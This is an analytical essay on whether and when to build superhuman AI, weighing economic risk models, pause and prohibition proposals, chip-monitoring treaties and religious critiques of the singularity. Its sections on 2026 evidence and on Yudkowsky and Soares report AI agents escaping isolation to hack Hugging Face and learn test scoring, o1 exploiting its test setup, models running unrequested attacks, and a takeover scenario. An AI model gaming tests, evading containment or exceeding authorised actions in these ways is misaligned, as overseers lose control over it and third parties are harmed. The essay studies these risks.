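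How much researchers must get right beforehand therefore depends on how suddenly machines improve. Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago built layer by layer until it could sustain a chain reaction. The process dies out if each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, but accelerates if each triggers 1.0006. He thinks a sharp jump is likely, in which case researchers must make the first such AI friendly at the first attempt. If improvement is gradual, researchers can learn from one another's mistakes, and the law can punish those who are careless. He would prepare for a jump either way, because he thinks the preparation would still be useful if improvement were gradual.

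*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the briefest case for starting early. It argues that human-level AI within a few decades can't be confidently predicted or ruled out, and that the stakes justify preparing for it. It also concedes that reducing the risks will get easier as advanced AI gets closer. Early work is therefore worth doing mainly where its benefits compound, such as by establishing a research field or training the people who will work in it. This is more believable than the claim that all early work is valuable.

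In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the argument to newspaper readers in *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, a Huffington Post article prompted by the science-fiction film *Transcendence*. They reasoned that human intelligence has produced everything civilisation has to offer, so AI that magnified it might help to end war, disease and poverty. They also warned that creating such AI could be both the biggest event in human history and the last. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can.

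The four scientists compared the world to someone who hears that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and replies, "We'll leave the lights on." The comparison vividly illustrates the neglect of the problem, and they could name only a few small non-profit institutes working on it. But it assumes that the arrival is certain and has a rough date, and the article establishes neither. It also leaves out the fact most important to the argument, that people build AI.

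### Why the pace stays open

The argument does not settle whether to build superhuman AI, because that depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much success is worth. Suppose the world without superhuman AI is worth 1, success is worth G, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is p, building has an expected value of (1 − p)G, which is better than never building if p is below 1 − 1/G.

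The cut-off is two thirds if success would make the world three times as good (G = 3), and one fifth if success would make it only a quarter better (G = 1.25). Someone who puts the risk at 30% should therefore favour building AI if G is 3 and oppose it if G is 1.25, even though AI is both a major threat and a major opportunity in either case.

People can also wait. Suppose a delay would cut p from 0.2 to 0.1 but reduce the value of success by d. Waiting is then worth 0.9(G − d) and building at once is worth 0.8G, so waiting is better if d is less than G/9. If G is 3, d must be less than a third of the value of the present world. Whether a five-year delay would reduce the value of success by that much depends on whose interests we count.

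If future generations count, a delay loses very little. A few decades are a negligible part of a future that could last a billion years, while a ninth of it is more than a hundred million years. The effect on the choice between building superhuman AI and never building it is less clear. G then includes everyone who would ever live after a success, but a world without superhuman AI would have descendants too. If those descendants would survive as long and live nearly as well, G could be close to 1, and even a small risk would be too much. G is very large only if humanity would otherwise die out early or stay far below what it could become.

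Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) is the best-known argument for patience on these grounds. Very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people around other stars, so each year of delay loses many potential worthwhile lives. Even if each star supported only a modest number of ordinary biological people, Bostrom estimated the loss at about 10^14 potential lives per second. He nevertheless concluded that people who want the most total happiness should focus on maximising the probability that colonisation eventually happens, rather than on hurrying it. He estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years, since galaxies last for billions of years and one per cent of a billion is ten million.

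Waiting to make AGI safer makes sense only if nothing else kills everyone in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against the steady risk of extinction from other causes. In this model, humanity should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than that year's extinction risk. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a launch risk of a few per cent. People who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher risk, because they will eventually die anyway.

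### Jones on wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses economics to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. This multiple rises as people get richer. In the model, they should keep using AI until the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly extinction risk.

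How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money loses its value:

- With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The best plan is to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- If extra money loses its value faster, with what economists call a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years. Consumption is then 57% higher and the total risk is 4%.
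- If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start at all on either assumption.

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures. The model is useful because it shows how much small changes to its assumptions affect the answer.

In Jones's second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI, and he calculates the highest risk worth taking. With a coefficient of 2, that risk is 4.9% if the AI brings 10% growth, and only 7.1% if it brings infinite wealth immediately. On his scale, well-being today is 6 and no amount of money can raise it above 7, so infinite wealth adds only a sixth. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that benefit anyway.

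Longer lives make much more difference. If the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk rises to 29% with fast growth and 30% with infinite wealth. The extra years alone would justify a risk of 25%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are in the same units, since both concern the chance of staying alive.

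When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but rises above 90% if AI also lengthens lives. The second result seems to contradict Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) because the two papers make different comparisons. Jones compares AI now with no AI ever, so refusing the gamble would deny longer lives to every future generation. Bostrom considers a delay, which affects only the generations who live before the benefits arrive.

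Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and spending on safety. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds safety progress during a pause. An August 2025 update reported an error in the code that calculated the best pauses, and with the corrected code a pause is the best choice in some cases. A peer-reviewed version of Jones's own paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, but the probability of extinction is still unknown.

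### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published 23 years after *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are alive now. He argues that building superintelligence is like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not like playing Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

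He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. G is then 35, so launching immediately increases life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If success adds only 20 years, G is 1.5 and the cut-off is 33%.

Few people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth. Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and later versions of his model account for this. On his curve, 35 times as many years are worth about 14 times as much, which would lower the 97% cut-off only to about 93%.

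Much of the difference between the two authors comes from their very different values of G. The rows for Jones follow him in using a coefficient of 2 and giving later years less weight.

| What success brings | Source | G | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite wealth, but no longer lives | Jones | 1.08 | 7% |
| Infinite wealth and lives twice as long | Jones | 1.44 | 30% |
| 20 extra years of life | Bostrom | 1.5 | 33% |
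| 1,360 extra years of life | Bostrom | 35 | 97% |

Even at a risk of 96%, just below the 97% cut-off, people may do better by waiting to launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of about eight months if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best delays for those starting risks are 2.6 and 3.9 years. Very slow progress also favours an early launch in many cases, because waiting achieves little.

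Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety once they can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing before its full release, usually for months or a few years. In his main example, safety work during the pause cuts the risk by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the year after that. These rates are guesses, and the advice to hurry towards AGI depends on them.

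His treatment of death also makes haste look better. He gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average of 40 more years of life but makes too many people die early. At 170,000 deaths a day, fewer than one person in a hundred dies in a year. The delay that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% is worthwhile until about a ninth of the people now alive have died. That takes less than five years at his rate but more than a decade at the actual rate, even allowing for the ageing of people now alive.

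Most of his calculations also assume that only superintelligence will greatly extend life. If people became confident that medicine developed without it would soon slow ageing by 90%, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He also considers a case where the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old after AGI is built but before it is released. The best pauses are then longer, but not dramatically so unless people discount the future lightly. In one scenario, with AGI available now and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, it is 14.9 years.

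The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits the young and comfortable. Jones finds that poorer people should accept larger gambles for higher living standards. But an AI that could kill everyone imposes the same gamble on all of them, including anyone who would have refused it, and neither model covers who may make that decision.

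Bostrom says his calculations don't imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. In a LessWrong reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct approach. Clark (2026), who co-founded a company that is trying to build superintelligence, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". That is a much stronger conclusion than Bostrom drew.

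### Evidence from 2026

None of these calculations uses a measured value of p or G. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about both the threat and the opportunity, but not enough to quantify either.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

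The break-in resembles the failure Yudkowsky described. The test rewarded a score, and the agents pursued it in ways OpenAI had not intended. The break-in also shows that isolating such agents is harder than OpenAI thought. However, OpenAI had set the agents to hacking, so this isn't a case of harmless software turning hostile. People also investigated the break-in and contained the agents afterwards. It is therefore good evidence that developers can lose control of what their systems do, but weak evidence that they could not regain it.

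The behaviour also appeared in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running without the company's cyber safeguards, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were all simulated, and the public version of Astra has safeguards. Still, the more capable model went beyond its instructions more often, which counts against the hope that obedience will improve with ability.

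The largest claims for AI's promise are in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was based on the same model's work. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem follows, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that the result is new. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and outside mathematicians have had almost no time to look for them.

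The main claim in biology is harder to assess. In September, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). The discovery may be real, but it is unclear how much Claude contributed to it.

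If most of the mathematics holds up, it will be impressive evidence that AI can do original intellectual work, but much less direct evidence that people could live for 1,400 years. A mathematician can check a proof at a desk, while a treatment for ageing has to work in human bodies, and trials would take years. Bostrom himself expects clinical trials to delay the medical benefits of systems just short of AGI.

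### Do huge stakes justify anything?

A common objection is that the argument would work equally well for any fantasy with large enough stakes, so anyone could use it to demand money for protection against an angry wizard. If the future could contain 10^30 lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it is worth 10^21 lives in expectation, more than any ordinary good deed could achieve.

This is a serious problem for anyone who places no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, and it affects the case for building AI as much as the case for caution. In Jones's model, someone with logarithmic utility should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and prefers utility functions with a ceiling, under which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit is worth little and infinite wealth justifies an extinction risk of only a few per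 cent.

The two-sided argument doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, though. The cut-offs in the table run from 7% to 97%, and a delay that lowers the risk from 20% to 10% is worth a ninth of the value of success, however large that value is. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion should conclude from the same calculation that a delay with serious drawbacks is pointless. The objection therefore works against people who appeal to the stakes without giving any reason to think the risk is substantial, but not against those who offer evidence for a risk of several per cent, although that evidence may be poor.

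Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to fund a small research field, which is reasonable even if the chance of needing it is low. Stopping an entire industry would cost far more, so justifying it requires a better estimate of the risk.

### Are the warnings advertising?

Another objection is that the threat and the promise are both sales talk. A company that calls its product dangerous enough to end the world is also calling it the most powerful product ever made, and investors may hear mainly the second claim. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in an article about Jones's work, describes "simultaneous cheerleading and doomsaying" about AI. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*).

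A commercial motive can't explain where the argument came from. Good described both the last invention and the need to control it in 1965, and Yudkowsky wrote his chapter when there was no such product to sell. Some of the argument's proponents did have an interest in it. Yudkowsky's institute depended on donations, and Tegmark had just co-founded one of the non-profits that the 2014 article mentioned. But people who raise money to study a danger have a different interest from companies that sell what they call dangerous.

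The objection is much stronger against particular claims by AI companies, especially those that outsiders can't check. Nobody outside OpenAI can freely test a model it hasn't released, and Anthropic had an interest in giving Claude a large share of the credit for the enzyme. Readers can reasonably discount such claims until other people have confirmed them.

A company's claims deserve more trust when they hurt the company. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised limits. A cynic could call even that a way of making the model sound exciting. That explanation fits the break-in at Hugging Face badly, because a company trying to advertise its power would be unlikely to reveal that it had taken a week to notice what its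 agents were doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

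## The case for slowing or forbidding superhuman AI

Some people believe that superhuman AI would cure most diseases and still want its builders to slow down or stop. They range from Yudkowsky, who now wants a worldwide halt, to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants to keep building it, but more slowly. They describe much the same danger but disagree about how much a few extra years would help.

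### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for an immediate halt to the development of superhuman AI. They predict that everyone will die if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and understanding, a condition the title omits. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) accordingly describes loss of control as the default outcome.

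Their argument begins with how companies make AI, which they describe as growing it instead of crafting it. Engineers start with billions of numbers and let a program adjust them repeatedly until the output scores well, rather than writing a language model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the finished numbers well enough to tell what the system is aiming at, so nobody can write the right aim into them.

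Training a system to succeed at hard tasks also teaches it to keep going when it meets an obstacle, and the authors argue that such a system will behave as if it wants things. Their example is a 2024 hacking test of OpenAI's o1 model. The server that o1 had to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a flaw in the test setup and used it to launch a copy that output the secret file.

The goals a trained AI system pursues may differ from what its trainers rewarded. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. A taste for sweetness once led people to energy-rich food, and they kept the taste after they learned to make sweeteners without calories. Someone who knew only what evolution selected for could hardly have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained machines to surprise their makers in the same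 way once the machines have options they lacked in training.

The rest of the argument is that a superintelligence with the wrong aim would overpower people. Very few aims are best served by a planet full of free and healthy people, so a superintelligence with some other aim would take the energy and materials they depend on, even without hating them. People would resist and lose. The middle of the book illustrates this with a story about an AI called Sable, which is not meant as a forecast. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they could not learn from this one. They can practise only on systems too weak to take over, and what they learn has to work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

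Evolution is good evidence that selecting for a result doesn't reliably produce a desire for that result. But developers can examine and correct an AI system, if only crudely, whereas evolution had no way to do either with brains. The break-in at Hugging Face fits what the authors expected, but chasing a test score is very different from having a goal that is incompatible with human survival.

A reader can reject the certainty in the title and still be alarmed. Suppose someone gives each of five claims an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are: AI systems will have aims, the aims will be wrong, those aims will be incompatible with human survival, people will lose the resulting conflict, and developers won't catch the fault beforehand. The chance that all five are true is then about 33%, slightly more than the highest risk Jones would accept in return for infinite wealth and lives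 twice as long.

### What Yudkowsky stopped believing

In 2000 Yudkowsky urged people to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He has since given up two premises, about twenty years apart.

He first gave up the belief that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and then do it. By his own later account, he had dropped it entirely by about 2003. He concluded that being good at reaching goals doesn't determine what the goals are. This ruined his argument about the race against superweapons, because a superintelligence without a conscience would be a worse weapon than those.

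He didn't ask anyone to stop at that point. For most of the next two decades he thought a small, careful group might learn to build a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built an unfriendly one. He gave up that hope publicly in April 2022, when he wrote on LessWrong that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. MIRI announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public persuasion ahead of research.

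Neither change fully explains why he came to support coercion. His *Singularitarian Principles* had opposed bans because bans would leave the work to rogue states and secret laboratories. He probably changed his mind partly because he came to believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone just as surely if a democracy built it. The technology also turned out to be easier to police than he had expected. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use as much electricity as a city and that inspectors can find.

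He still hopes for minds greater than those of humans today. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using biotechnology to make people smarter, so that they might eventually solve the problem. Vinge had listed this as one of four routes to the singularity.

### What the campaigns ask for

Most campaigners want less than the measures proposed in the book. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement gives reasons that range from economic obsolescence to extinction, so people can sign it without believing that everyone will die. This helped it attract an unusual mixture of supporters. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised an earlier warning about extinction, counted five Nobel laureates among them, along with religious leaders and politicians of the left and right.

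CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the day the letter was released. By that evening the Future of Life Institute claimed more than 15,000, and a copy of the statement's page from 26 July 2026 shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was open only to employees of leading AI companies, whose own work a slowdown would affect. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 a few days later, including Amodei, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for a way to coordinate later, not for any change of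 pace now. Fortune (2026) called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

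| Proposal | What people would do | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Halt the development of superhuman AI everywhere | Until people understand how to build it safely |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Accept "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" | Until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably", and the public strongly supports it |
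| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Have the US government support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development | No slowdown requested yet |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Put outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate among democracies, then seek agreement with authoritarian governments | Perhaps "an extra year or two" |

The important disagreement is about how much researchers could learn during a delay. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. If he is right, a year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk, and the conditions in the Superintelligence Statement might be met fairly soon. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that lessons from weak systems won't carry over to strong ones, a delay would mainly postpone the catastrophe. Nobody has yet been able to test whether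 those lessons carry over to a system stronger than its makers.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in his version. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which appeals to a company already among the leaders.

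### The proposals of November 2026

Some campaigners had meanwhile grown less patient. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the groups want a court to bar further development of the most advanced models, and they cite statements by the companies' own leaders that the work is dangerous. They still have to persuade a judge that these statements make the work an unfair business practice.

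On 30 November, Amodei turned his plan into proposals that a legislature could use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and official power to block models that fail safety standards matched to their abilities. It also proposes a speed limit on the automation of AI research. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining of Next AI Model by Over Six Weeks* (2026), a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.

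People and older models would continue the research during the wait. If a new model doubled the speed of research, a company that waited 90 days would lose 45 days of progress at the new speed. If the model made research ten times faster, the company would lose 81 days. The limit therefore has more effect as AI does more of the work, which is sensible. It would also stop the intervals between generations from shrinking towards zero, as they do in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument. But if each generation were twice as capable as the last, four generations a year would still mean a sixteenfold improvement every year.

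Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on itself. Mynavi News reports that the company has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will delay further if its safeguards aren't ready. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

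### Rivals and secret projects

The usual objection to all these proposals is that someone else will carry on developing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that progress may have to slow, in an industry where no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, so even a sincere promise to stop achieves little.

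Companies that fear for their own survival may be in a different position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs face a 10% risk of catastrophe if both go slowly and a 25% risk if either races. A lab then gains by racing alone only if winning is worth over 20% more to it than sharing success, because its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 90% to 75%, and 0.9 divided by 0.75 is 1.2. Otherwise, each lab prefers to go slowly as long as the other does. But if its rival is already racing, a lab that goes slowly loses the race without lowering the risk. Two such labs could keep an agreement to go slowly if each could check on the other, but would probably abandon it if they couldn't.

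Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay, reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A unilateral pause of two years would use up that lead, but an agreement that included China would not. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that covered everyone. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply to such a pause. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes people can build it safely.

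An agreement would need something that inspectors can count, and advanced chips are the best candidate. A handful of factories make them, and nearly all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty along these lines in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked chips, limited the size of training runs and checked what large data centres were doing. Governments would have to declare the chips they already own as well as new ones, and agree on a response to cheating.

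Yudkowsky and Soares would require international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that, so eight could do about 10^23 operations a year. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or about 200 years on eight chips.

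The limit would weaken with time. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, then by the end of the eighth year the same eight chips could train an equivalent of GPT-4 within a year. GPT-4 threatened nobody's survival, but a limit meant to prevent a dangerous model would weaken in the same way. The book therefore also proposes stopping research into more efficient training, though such research is far harder to inspect than a building.

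Checking how people use declared chips is also difficult. Much of the computing in modern training goes into having a model attempt problems and scoring its answers, which from outside looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would need access to records, or ways to rerun a sample of the work, without learning every trade secret. Amodei's embedded evaluators are a small trial of this. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, because they have intellectual property to hide.

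Inspectors have to find a secret project before it succeeds, but they don't have to find every hidden chip. A project that hides from satellites, suppliers and its own staff will usually be smaller and slower than an open one, which gives inspectors some time, though less as AI methods improve.

### Lives lost to delay

Amodei feels the harm of delay personally because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Even after counting the harm from delay, a pause of a few years is defensible at many levels of risk, but an indefinite ban is harder to justify to someone who is ill now.

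Supporters of a ban have two answers. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, so it would cure no one. This answer works only for people who roughly share their estimate of the risk. The Superintelligence Statement instead distinguishes superintelligence from "innovative AI tools", which its supporters would not ban. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a useful medical tool and has no ability to take over. But the promise of curing most diseases within a decade depends on AI that can do research in general, and the more of that research a system can do, the closer it comes to what the signatories want to prohibit.

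### The power to enforce a ban

Peter Thiel, an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, is now one of the best-known critics of its present programme. In interviews and lectures in 2024 and 2025, he argued that fear of catastrophe is the most likely route to a totalitarian world government, because people frightened by nuclear weapons, climate change or AI will give up their freedom to whoever promises peace and safety. He put this in Christian terms, describing the Antichrist as a ruler who gains power by talking constantly about Armageddon, and named Yudkowsky as an example. He also thinks that technology outside computing has stagnated for decades and that stopping AI would make this worse.

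The concern doesn't depend on the religious language. A body that could prevent anyone on Earth from training a powerful model would need inspectors in every country and force to back them up. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a secular version of the complaint in response to Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker reports his objection that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also said that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from competitors.

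Limits on AI could be enforced without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites in well over a hundred countries for decades without governing any of them. An agency that counted chips would have similarly narrow powers, and most people would never meet one of its inspectors. Racing to build superintelligence also concentrates power. A company or state that controlled a superintelligence could rule everyone else with far less effort than a treaty organisation could.

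Thiel's objection becomes much stronger as methods improve. An agency that began by monitoring a few hundred data centres might have to monitor small collections of chips ten years later, and then research papers and the people who write them. The agency could also last much longer than its founders intended. The Superintelligence Statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, and an agency whose authority ended with that decision would have a reason to delay it. Member states could give the agency a fixed term that they had to vote to renew, but any major power that wanted to resume the race would then only have to vote no.

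## The case that the singularity is a faith or a cult

Thiel invoked the Antichrist against people who want to stop AI, but other critics had already used religious language against people who look forward to the singularity. *Future of AI 5* (2016), a blog post about the debates that followed breakthroughs in machine learning, calls their belief "Singularism" and gives it prophets and a Day of Judgment. Remarks like this tend to combine three charges: that the singularity retells an old religious story, that people believe in it without evidence, and that it benefits the people who preach it. Each could be true without the others. A forecast can resemble a religious apocalypse and still rest on good evidence, as does astronomers' prediction that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. People can also profit from making a forecast that turns out to be correct.

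### An old story with new machines

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made the most careful case for the resemblance to religion. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings such as the Book of Revelation. In the ancient texts, God will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, set up a perfect kingdom, and give people glorified bodies so they can live there forever. In the modern books, evolution takes the place of God and will soon overcome the limits of the body, and people will live forever as software.

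Geraci calls this set of hopes "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, define it in four parts:

- The world divides into mind and body, and likewise into machine and biology, or software and hardware.
- People feel alienated, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world of computation, inhabited by AIs, will end this condition.
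- People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

The parallel extends to details. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the old world ends, and in the modern version technology creates an earthly paradise before machines replace biological life. Moravec and Kurzweil both expect to resurrect the dead as near-perfect simulations. Geraci points out that Kurzweil himself has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion.

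Geraci uses Japan to show that robots can inspire hopes other than uploading. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, they often had Shinto priests perform rituals for them. In Shinto, both natural and man-made objects can have spiritual power. Popular Japanese writing about robots draws on Shinto and Buddhism and doesn't rely on the idea of escaping the body. If engineering alone had produced the dream of uploading, one would expect it to be equally common in Japan and the United States. Geraci admits that the comparison needs considerably more data.

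His definition fits Kurzweil and Moravec very well but others much less well. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has none of the four parts. A Singularitarian in Yudkowsky's sense could be someone who hoped for nothing more exotic than fast economic growth. Singularitarians also had to be willing to share everyone else's fate, whereas an apocalypse usually separates the righteous from the wicked. People who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone have no paradise to offer.

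Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, uses a broader category that does include them. Technological millenarianism covers beliefs that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. It also covers fears with a sound basis. One of Crockford's examples is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because programs stored the year as two digits. Very little went wrong that night, but the fault was real, and programmers had spent years repairing it.

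### How far the story has spread

Geraci also argues that Apocalyptic AI has become widespread, but his evidence is mixed. In a survey he promoted on a robotics website and elsewhere, 30% of robotics enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. However, respondents chose to take part, and many people read books they don't believe. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineers' magazine with a circulation above 385,000, published a special report on the singularity in June 2008, but most of its contributors thought the event was very far off or impossible. A 2007 report by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate course, but students could take it without believing that their minds would be uploaded.

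Many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci they had never discussed these claims before. He thinks faith in the singularity is more common among AI researchers, but his evidence for this is thin. It consists of a few conference sessions and a joke by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who complained that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. Geraci's examples show that people in influential places had heard of the idea by 2010, but not how many believed it.

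### Why the resemblance doesn't settle the matter

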